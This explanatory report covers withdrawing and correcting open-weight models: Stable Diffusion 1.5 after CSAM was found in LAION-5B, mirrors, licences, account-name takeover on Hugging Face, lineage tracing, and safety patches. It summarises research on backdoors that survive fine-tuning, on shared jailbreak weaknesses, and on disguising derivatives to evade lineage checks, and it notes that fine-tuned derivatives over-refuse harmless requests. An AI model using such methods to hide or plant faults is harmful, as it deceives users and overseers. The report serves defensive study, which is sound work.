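Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a model that generates images from written descriptions. The New York company Runway published its weights in October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. By the time Runway removed the model's page in August 2024, many people had their own copies, and the licence allowed them to share them. Runway therefore could not stop new downloads as PyPI could with the malicious LiteLLM versions, because nearly everyone got LiteLLM from one registry.

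### From the Stanford report to the removal

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion web links to images with captions. The German non-profit LAION had compiled the list and published it for anyone to use. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared hashes of the images with databases of known abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. Classifiers and searches for similar images produced further candidates, which outside organisations checked.

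LAION learned from Bloomberg about the report a day before its publication. It took the dataset down on 19 December (LAION, 2023) and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August, more than eight months after that report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that a researcher at Berkeley had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, so it may not have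 been a response to the Stanford finding.

### Cleaning, retraining and removing copies

News reports often covered the dataset and the model together, which makes it easy to assume that correcting one corrected the other. Three separate corrections were possible:

| Correction | What it would change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the dataset | What future models learn from | LAION did this in eight months |
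| Retraining the model | The version that new users download | Runway did not do this |
| Removing existing copies | What people can still run | Runway removed only its own page |

LAION cleaned the dataset by matching it against about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). Probably more than half of those links were already dead. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its filters found suspicious. Companies that had downloaded the old dataset could compare it with the new one and delete whatever was missing. Nobody could use the comparison to find the illegal links, because they were mixed in with tens of millions of harmless ones. But each company had to do this deletion itself. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority holds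 the images in such a dataset.

None of this affected Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a model does not use its training data after training. For this to have any effect, Runway would have had to train the model again. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* estimates that training the first generation of the model took 150,000 GPU hours, or about 24 days on the 256 GPUs it lists.

Removing 2,236 links before retraining might not have been enough either. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that models may be able to combine separate concepts from their training data in harmful ways. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may therefore be able to generate abuse images even if its training data contained none. To prevent this, a developer would have to filter out much more than the known abuse images.

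### Where the model is now

Other Hugging Face users soon put the model back. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the software project Comfy-Org says that its copy is hash-identical to Runway's file and that it keeps the model for purposes such as testing old systems. The most popular mirror belongs to a community account that labels its models "legacy deprecated". Hugging Face did not remove that mirror, and in *Change model repo id*, Hugging Face staff member hysts edited an app to fetch the model from it.

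Hugging Face normally shows downloads for the past month. Runway's page showed 5.41 million in early August 2024, according to *stable*, a collection of links by the user aaaaxaaaa. The main mirror's Hugging Face page showed 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. By March 2026 the mirror's count had fallen to 1.51 million, still the second highest in Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a list of several dozen image models.

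These figures include downloads by automated systems and leave out anyone who runs a saved copy. The decline may have little to do with the removal, since by 2026 the model was more than three years old and had much better competitors.

People also continue to build on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In April 2025, Hugging Face's *LoRA text2image fine-tuning* page listed 2,562 adapters for the deleted original. Hugging Face's *DiffusionLAIR SD1.5*, a derivative available in September 2026, was on a list of 397 fine-tuned versions. Such lists include only derivatives whose makers recorded the base model, so finding the rest requires other methods. Some companies also offered the model as a service. DeepInfra still listed it in September 2025, a year after Runway removed it.

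### Who could enforce the licence?

Runway released the model under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which bans certain uses, including any that exploit or harm minors. Paragraph 7 of the licence requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. In principle, a publisher could use this clause to get users to replace a faulty version.

Suppose the clinic's open-weight model has this licence and its publisher releases a version that no longer recommends double doses. If the clinic ignored the new version for a year, the publisher could argue that it had broken the licence. The clinic could reply that it needed time to test the new version and retrain its adapter, and that the licence sets no deadline. The publisher would first have to discover that the clinic was using the model, which it could not learn from a download count.

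Stable Diffusion 1.5 had no corrected version to move to. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, had released version 2.0 in November 2022, but a different company had released 1.5, so it is doubtful whether 2.0 counts as the latest version of the same model.

It is also unclear who could have brought a claim. The licence gives rights to the licensor, meaning the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised. The model card names the researchers Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser as the developers. When Runway published the model, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. Users argued over the dispute in the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*.

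Even an undisputed owner could not easily have acted against the mirrors. According to the original model card, a copy of which survives on Hugging Face, anyone may redistribute the weights if they pass on the licence and its restrictions. The licence also describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable. A licensor would have a stronger case against someone who used the model for a banned purpose, but would first have to find that person.

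Victims have no rights under the licence because they are not parties to it. Some have sued AI companies instead. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports on a case against Stability AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. A ruling against Stability AI might lead to compensation and discourage similar releases, but it would not delete the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

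### How a removal can break other products

Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author and name, such as "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5", whenever they start on a new machine. When Runway deleted its page, one app on Hugging Face crashed with the message "Repository Not Found". Some programs that used other models also failed, because Diffusers, a popular library for running image models, looked up settings on Runway's page when it loaded a derivative from a single file. The Hugging Face user dn6 explained the next day that loading would still work for people with a saved copy of the page, and that everyone else should point the library to another page.

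Some instructions still gave Runway's address for the model about two years after the removal. The *stable-diffusion-v1.5* documentation page for Xinference, a program that runs models, listed it in June 2026. The sample code in Hugging Face's *diffusiondb-sd15-lora*, a project from August 2026, also used it.

A stranger taking over the abandoned name is more dangerous, because the product may keep running. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that download the model by name then receive the stranger's files.

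This can also happen when the original model has only moved. If one company buys another and transfers its models, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nothing appears to change. But if the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and requests go to the stranger's model.

Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. The researchers found models in each catalogue whose authors had deleted their accounts. They then registered an abandoned account name themselves and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When the platforms deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the environment it ran in. They then removed the malicious code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that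 referred to names a stranger could claim.

Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes no fix by either and says the risk remains.

Runway avoided creating this risk by keeping its account when it deleted the model. In February 2025 the account was still registered, with a note that the company no longer maintained it. Any publisher can likewise keep its account at no cost.

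Users can protect themselves by requesting a model by its *commit hash* as well as its name. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository and gives every recorded version a commit hash, computed from the files and their history. If a stranger takes over the name, a request for the old hash fails instead of loading the wrong model. DiffusionLAIR gives the commit hash of the copy it started from, so others can check that they have the same base model.

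Pinning a model to a commit hash does not keep it available after it is deleted, so Unit 42 also recommends storing a checked copy on a server the user controls. If the clinic did both, neither a deletion nor a takeover would affect its assistant.

### What hubs and hosts can still do

Open weights cannot be recalled from private computers, but most users don't keep an archive of old models and depend on somebody to supply one. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". The model would then be harder to find, and some people would not bother to look for it.

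Withdrawing open weights is harder when platforms don't act together. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models from eight sites. The models' makers had advertised them for purposes that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict, most often sexual images. About 12% of the models remained accessible after their original site had banned them, largely because of one archive with no published content policy. The model-sharing site Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day Wang and colleagues saw its models suddenly move to that archive in large numbers.

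*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found the same pattern on the message board 4chan, where 98.7% of the sexual image models that users shared came through a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once. Users have also uploaded removed models to Hugging Face. 404 Media found users sharing a program that copied models there from Civitai in batches.

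These findings show that a ban by one site does little, but pressure on the sites that copy models and the companies that store them might work. Wang and colleagues attribute the copying of about 41% of the models to the sites themselves, which could stop it without tracking down users. The archive in their study mostly links to files on other platforms, so the companies that store those files could delete them, though they would still need to recognise files that someone had altered or renamed.

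Companies that run models for users have more control than those that only offer downloads, because they can filter each image before anyone sees it, but few seem to do so. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes tests by the non-profit AI Forensics in June 2026. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing apps on Hugging Face undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when asked, and only 3% of the apps the group audited checked their outputs. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual images made without the subject's consent.

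### What developers can do before release

The other reply is that a publisher should correct weights before publication, since it cannot take them back. One way is a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model through its own service, where it can withdraw or change the model at any time, and publishes the weights later. Another is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

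The Chinese company Moonshot did both with Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026. It released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot may not have planned the delay as a safety measure, but it left twelve days to find faults. Even a test on real users can miss a fault that nobody is measuring, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

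Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what the filter removed.

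Filtering seems to have had a larger effect on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched for models and content using three sexual terms and got at least 179,345 results for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, but only 128 for version 2. Part of the gap may be due to lower overall use of version 2. The filter did not stop people from making sexual images, because they could keep using version 1.5 or move to SDXL, a later Stability AI model, which had at least 300,000 results.

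Users can also fine-tune the model on material the developer left out, which puts that material back. *Video Deepfake Abuse* therefore recommends that developers try this before release, and notes that few have. A developer who skips this test doesn't know how easily others could change the model once it is published.

### The advantage of weights nobody can withdraw

Many users benefit because nobody can withdraw the model. Businesses that relied on Claude Fable 5 lost it within hours, but the clinic's open-weight model would have kept running whatever its publisher or a government ordered. A provider also could not have retired it, pointed its name to a different model or changed its behaviour overnight, as providers have done with closed models.

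The clinic's test results would also continue to apply to the model it runs, as long as it didn't change its serving stack. Researchers benefit similarly because they can repeat an old experiment on exactly the same weights.

In return, the clinic takes over the work a provider would otherwise do. If someone discovers that the model gives dangerous advice about missed tablets, its publisher has no list of users to warn and cannot install a fix on the clinic's server. Someone at the clinic has to notice the announcement, work out whether it applies to their fine-tuned version and, if it does, switch the model off until they have a replacement.

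## Finding the derivatives of a faulty model

People who use a derivative may not know which model it came from, so they may not act on a publisher's warning about that model even if they see it. Hugging Face's records link some derivatives to the models they came from, and researchers have developed ways to infer other links.

### How far flagged models had spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied models that already carried a public warning. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face and publishes its findings in a database, which listed 16,977 unsafe models in January 2026. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of these models, and searched Hugging Face for apps that used one and derivatives that named one as their base model.

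| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

A model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone runs the program, and the name that appeared most often belongs to a model that developers use mainly for automated tests. But the search could not cover private code or programs that assemble a model's name while they run, so Nguyen and colleagues think the true exposure is probably higher.

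Some of the warnings may be wrong. JFrog (2025) reported that over 96% of the models that one type of scan marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face were harmless. JFrog had a competing scanner to promote, and its figure may not apply to Protect AI's database. But Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also says that code inside a model file is not always malicious.

One flagged model, a classifier that judges the sentiment of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads. Its file uses Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues found the classifier's name in 449 code repositories and 82 apps. The classifier had 24 recorded derivatives, which accounted for about half of all downloads of the 419. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, though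 several had triggered warnings.

The 20 derivatives that kept the old format may not have inherited the problem, because fine-tuning normally produces a new file, which need not contain code hidden in the old one. But anyone who loaded the original to fine-tune it may have run that code on their own computer.

### What a derivative inherits

Most of the warnings in this study concern model files. The researchers looked closely at how programs used 289 of the flagged models. Of these, 237 had a fault that could run code on loading and 59 had one that could do so during use. None had a known *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The clinic's wrong advice about missed tablets would be a different kind of fault, because it comes from the learned weights. Whether a derivative needs correcting depends on where the fault lies:

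| Location of the fault | When a derivative inherits it | What may remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | If the new file contains the same code | Saving the weights in a safer format |
| Architecture (the structure of the model's calculations) | If it keeps the faulty structure | Rebuilding the model with a sound structure |
| Learned weights | Often, at least in part | Further training, in some cases |

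Derivatives seem to inherit file faults fairly rarely. Only 43 of the 419 derivatives were flagged, although the lack of scans makes this figure unreliable. Of another 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Many file faults probably begin when someone saves the derivative, so warning the parent's users would not reveal them.

Faults in the architecture are much harder to remove. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that backdoors built into the structure of image models survived retraining, which would erase a backdoor stored in the weights. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), reports that they also survive fine-tuning and resetting the weights.

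The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning removes faults from a model's learned weights. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases tended to survive fine-tuning, even on data without those biases. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found inherited biases, but showed that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them. Results also vary for backdoors, which are faults planted deliberately. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effect after several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last kept over 99%.

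Language models also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to 150 small models and recorded which jailbreak prompts worked on each. Models built from the same pretrained weights failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same data. A publisher that learns of such a weakness in a model should therefore look first for other models built from the same weights. The models in each comparison had the same safety training, so a derivative fine-tuned for a different purpose may share fewer of its parent's weaknesses.

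### Why recorded lineage is incomplete

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that people who upload a derivative can name its base model in the "base_model" field. Hugging Face then shows the parent on the derivative's page and includes the derivative in searches for the parent's descendants. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent. People fill some of the gaps by hand. In *add base model metadata*, for example, the Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed a model's missing entry, and another user accepted it.

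Even where the parent is known, the record may not include the method used to make the derivative. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were empty. They trained a program to infer the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of chains of derivation they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788, though the added chains are only as reliable as the program's guesses. The method matters to a publisher because, for example, fine-tuning may be intended to correct what a model has learned, while compression is not.

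A simple text search can also help. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a program that ignores the base-model field and lists every model named in a derivative's description. The list contained the right parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derivatives. The program would probably do worse on models with little documentation.

Records can also be deliberately false. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of deception. Someone may hide a model's origin by pruning its weights or fine-tuning it over several generations, or may falsely claim credit for making the parent of somebody else's model. A publisher that relied on records alone would miss the hidden derivatives and might send notices about models unrelated to the faulty one.

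### Comparing samples of the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent. The program modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, uses this to infer a model's parent:

1. It downloads 100–300 MB of the model's weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes and avoids downloading the full 15 GB.
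2. It takes the samples from the same positions in every model of the same shape, so that it can compare them number by number.
3. It measures four kinds of similarity with each of 37 base models. One compares the sampled weights directly, and another compares mathematical properties that stay the same if someone rearranges the weights.
4. It combines the results into a probability. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and an inconclusive result between 0.50 and 0.90.

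The direct comparison can clearly separate related models from unrelated ones. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 real models whose publishers had documented the parent model. They scored 13 of these, and the program identified the right parent for each. It also made no false matches among 107 pairs of unrelated models. The highest probability it gave an unrelated pair was 0.66, which counts as inconclusive.

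The program was not expected to handle the other two models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, and it returned no result for a compressed copy in a format it could not fully read. Leaving these two out is reasonable in a test of the method, but a publisher looking for derivatives would have missed both and found only 13 of the 15.

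The test was also small. If the 107 pairs were independent, a program whose true rate of false matches was up to 2.8% would still have had at least a 5% chance of making no mistakes.

Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. If the parents have the values 0.20 and 0.60 at some position and the merged model has 0.32, the mix is 70% of the first and 30% of the second. The program finds the proportions that best fit about half a million positions.

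The maker of Monarch-7B had published the proportions of its three parent models as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the program estimated them at 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The user also has to supply a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left another model's true parent off the list but included its grandparents, the program gave one grandparent a 44% share.

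Someone who wants to disguise a derivative can reorder or rotate its weights, which defeats three of the four comparisons. The fourth is meant to detect derivatives despite these changes, but Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim it will work against a determined opponent, especially one with the resources to retrain the model heavily. Ordinary further training may be less of an obstacle. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes another lineage test that still identified a descendant of Llama-2-7B after 500 billion tokens of further training.

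### Tracing gains in likelihood

If a derivative is available only through an API, its weights can't be inspected. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, TRACE-Edge, that instead uses the probabilities some APIs return. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model gives to the answers it was trained on, and that the model's descendants tend to keep this increase.

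1. The investigator collects example questions and answers for each task that anyone may have used for fine-tuning.
2. For each model, the program calculates the average *log-likelihood* of the answers, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token.
3. For every pair of models, it calculates how much the log-likelihood changes on each task between the possible parent and the possible child.
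4. It scores the pair. A true child should have gained on one task and stayed about the same on the others, so the score is the largest gain minus either the second-largest gain or the size of the largest loss, whichever is greater.
5. It chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on booking appointments, and someone else then fine-tunes the booking model on questions about medicines. The changes might be:

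| Possible parent → child | Booking | Medicines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → booking model | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Base → medicines model | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.2 |
| Booking model → medicines model | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Medicines model → booking model | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The medicines model scores higher as a child of the booking model (0.6) than as a child of the base (0.2), so the program places it under the booking model. The negative score in the last row rules out the reverse order.

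Ogawa and colleagues built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each. TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74% of models when given the actual training examples, and for 55.8% when given similar examples from outside the training data. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so the lower figure is more realistic for a publisher. Comparing the weights directly recovered every link in all 25 trees but did not show which model came first. TRACE-Edge is therefore mainly useful when the weights are unavailable or the order matters.

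The order in which the models were derived matters if a fault began in a derivative such as the booking model, because only that model's descendants need a warning. If the base model has the fault, every model in the tree needs one.

The method assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree and knows all the fine-tuning tasks. Neither is likely on Hugging Face, where people delete models or keep them private. The method can't handle merged models because it gives each model only one parent. It also doesn't test whether a model belongs in the tree, so the publisher needs another way to exclude unrelated models. Ogawa and colleagues did not test it against a provider that disguises a model by altering the probabilities its API returns.

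### Whom to notify

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a publisher has chosen whom to notify. Precision is the share of notices that concern real derivatives. Recall (the statistical term, not a product recall) is the share of real derivatives that the notices cover.

Suppose the publisher of the clinic's open-weight model learns that the model recommends double doses. Hugging Face hosts 1,000 derivatives of the model and 100,000 unrelated models. Of the derivatives, 400 correctly name the model as their base. To find the derivatives, the publisher can rely on these records or use a matching program with a strict or a loose threshold. The strict threshold finds 80% of the derivatives and wrongly matches one in 2,000 unrelated models. The loose one finds 90% and wrongly matches one in 200.

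| | Records only | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives found | 400 | 800 | 900 |
| Derivatives missed | 600 | 200 | 100 |
| Unrelated models matched | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Precision | 100% | 94% | 64% |
| Recall | 40% | 80% | 90% |

Even a false-match rate of half a percent would make more than a third of the notices wrong, because unrelated models far outnumber derivatives. A rate of 2.8%, which modelDNA's small test cannot rule out, would produce 2,800 false matches. At two minutes per model, one computer would also need about 140 days to check all the models.

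Each missed derivative keeps giving the wrong advice. If each one answers 200 messages a day, as the clinic's does, faulty models will answer 40,000 messages a day under the strict threshold and 20,000 under the loose one. People may also have built further models on a missed derivative.

A false match may lead someone to withdraw a sound model and, if made public, can damage the reputation of the model's maker. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and the dispute made international news while no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Partly for this reason, Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match and set a high threshold for declaring a match. JFrog points out that too many mistaken warnings also teach people to ignore them.

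Their priority makes sense for disputes over who copied whom, but a publisher sending a safety notice can ask for much less than an admission. It could privately send a few questions about missed tablets to the makers of all 1,400 models matched at the loose threshold and ask them to check how their models answer. This would reach 100 more derivatives than the strict threshold would, but it would also lead to 450 more unnecessary checks. That seems worthwhile if a check takes an hour. The checks would also show which derivatives had inherited the fault. Before publicly listing models as faulty or demanding that a host remove them, the publisher should use the strict threshold and confirm the fault in each model.

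A hub could also warn users directly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that download software should display a warning when someone requests a flagged model. The warning would reach users the publisher cannot identify, but it would appear for a derivative only if someone had linked that derivative to the faulty model or flagged it separately.

### Derivatives that remain invisible

The clinic's fine-tuned model would not appear in any of these searches, because it exists only on the clinic's servers. An AI bill of materials would help the clinic recognise the base model's name in an announcement.

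The current version of modelDNA also cannot read public models published only in PyTorch's older ".bin" format, which 20 of the sentiment classifier's 24 derivatives use.

A model trained on another model's outputs shares none of its weights, so comparing weights cannot reveal the connection. Behavioural fingerprinting might show that two models give similar answers, but similar training data could also explain this. OpenAI could trace how its models' tendency to mention goblins had spread to a later model because it had the training data for both. A publisher whose model's outputs end up in another company's training data does not have that data to search.

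## Repairing fine-tuned derivatives

A publisher that has found the derivatives of a faulty model still has to correct them. Releasing a corrected base model does not change the derivatives, because fine-tuning produces a separate set of weights. If the publisher of the clinic's open-weight model releases version 2, which no longer recommends double doses, the clinic's server will still run version 1 plus the changes from the clinic's own training.

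The clinic can fine-tune version 2 on its own examples, add a patch to its current model, or leave that model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs.

### Fine-tuning again

Repeating the fine-tuning on version 2 is the most thorough repair because it starts from weights without the fault. The clinic needs its old training examples and settings, and time to repeat its tests. A business that downloaded someone else's derivative often has neither the examples nor the settings.

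The new training can cause problems of its own. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found that nine of 11 small public derivatives scored lower than the models they came from on an average of four measures of safety and usefulness. The clinic would therefore have to test its new model's answers about missed tablets even if the publisher had already tested version 2.

Customers of a closed model can retrain only if the provider lets them. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Eight days after that date, the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models shut down along with their fine-tuned versions. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a customer noted that only GPT-4.1 variants were open to ordinary fine-tuning.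 If that is still true, a model trained on the last permitted day will run for only eight days.

OpenAI recommends a replacement for each retired model, but customers may not be able to fine-tune it. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano were due to shut down on 23 October. According to a reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), their users could move to the recommended replacement, GPT-5 nano, but could not fine-tune it. GPT-5 nano is due to shut down on 11 December, seven weeks after GPT-4.1 nano.

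Microsoft will run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, 76 days longer than OpenAI will. To use this option, customers had to start fine-tuning with Microsoft by 31 March 2026, more than six months before OpenAI announced GPT-4o's shutdown date.

App developers have lost a similar option on Apple's devices. Apple let them train adapters for the language model built into its operating systems. Each adapter worked with only one version of that model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple changed it. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page, the last release of the training software does not work with version 27 of the operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked about a successor and was told that Apple had stopped supporting adapters as of version 27. A reply in another thread, *Download link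 broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, pointed developers to a newer framework called Core AI.

None of these companies presented the change as a safety correction. But if one of them replaced a base model for safety reasons, customers with fine-tuned versions would have the same problem.

### Adding the difference between two versions

A patch avoids retraining. Let *θ* stand for all the weights of a model. If the publisher has a safer and a less safe version of the same base, it can subtract one from the other and add the result to a derivative:

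*θ*(patched) = *θ*(derivative) + *γ* × [*θ*(safer base) − *θ*(less safe base)]

*γ* sets the strength of the patch. For the clinic, the less safe base is version 1 and the safer one is version 2. With *γ* = 1, the result is the same as adding the clinic's old fine-tuning changes to version 2. The formula therefore also describes keeping an old adapter and replacing the model underneath it.

The method works if the fine-tuning and the correction don't interfere with each other. A toy model with two weights shows how they can interfere. The weight *a* sets how strongly the model detects a question about doubling a dose, and *b* sets how strongly it responds to that detection. The model warns the patient if *a* × *b* is at least 2. Version 2 differs from version 1 only in *b*, so the patch adds 0 to *a* and 2 to *b*.

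| Model | *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | Warns the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Version 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Version 1 fine-tuned for booking | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | No |
| Booking model with patch | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.19 | Yes |
| Version 1 fine-tuned for writing letters | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Letter model with patch | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | No |

Training on letters made the model worse at recognising the dangerous question, so strengthening the response has little effect. The publisher could triple the patch's strength, which would bring the letter model's score to 2.1 but the booking model's to 7.59. If a harmless question about tablets triggers recognition 30% as strongly as the dangerous question does, the booking model would score 2.28 on it and give a needless warning.

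In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with RESTA, an existing method that adds such a difference. They applied it to two fine-tuned models, one from a simulated malicious customer and one from an ordinary customer, raising its strength equally for both. The malicious customer's model went from 10.5% safe answers to 74.4%, but the ordinary customer's model fell from 50.4% to 6.3% on a test of summarising conversations.

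### Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi, who work at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, make a patch without needing a second version of the base:

1. They give the base model harmful and harmless prompts and record the numbers inside each layer just before it starts to answer.
2. In each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gives a *safety direction*, a pattern of activity associated with refusing.
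3. They make a small adapter that strengthens the layer's output along that direction, by 20% in the smaller base models.
4. They add the same adapter to every derivative of that base.

Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single GPU. The operator can easily roll back the patch by detaching the adapter. The patch has to come from the same model family as the derivative, because the directions in Llama and Qwen models are almost unrelated.

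The main test covered 14 small models, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family. Two were the safety-trained base models that served as reference points, and eleven were derivatives that other people published on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi also count the last one, Meta's Llama model before it was trained to follow instructions, as a derivative. They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, with about 60% of each used to find the direction and the rest for scoring. They tried six ways of calculating the direction, and the results below come from one of the two they emphasise. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

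| Average score | Llama base | Llama derivatives | With patch | Qwen base | Qwen derivatives | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
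| All four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the Llama group's score by 4.2 points on average, and the patch restored 2.3 of them, or about 55%. On harmful requests, fine-tuning lowered the group's score by 4.9 points and the patch raised it by 8.5, so the group ended up safer than the base model. In the Qwen group, the patch restored 2.8 of the 7.7 points lost to fine-tuning, or about 36%.

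The patch did little for the abilities that had suffered most, so "recovered" overstates the result. It restored none of the 9.5 points that the Llama derivatives had lost in knowledge and reasoning. The Qwen derivatives had lost 20.1 points on harmless requests, mostly because they refused too often, and the patch lowered their score by another 1.9. The averages rose because the patched models refused more harmful requests and more requests for help with cyberattacks.

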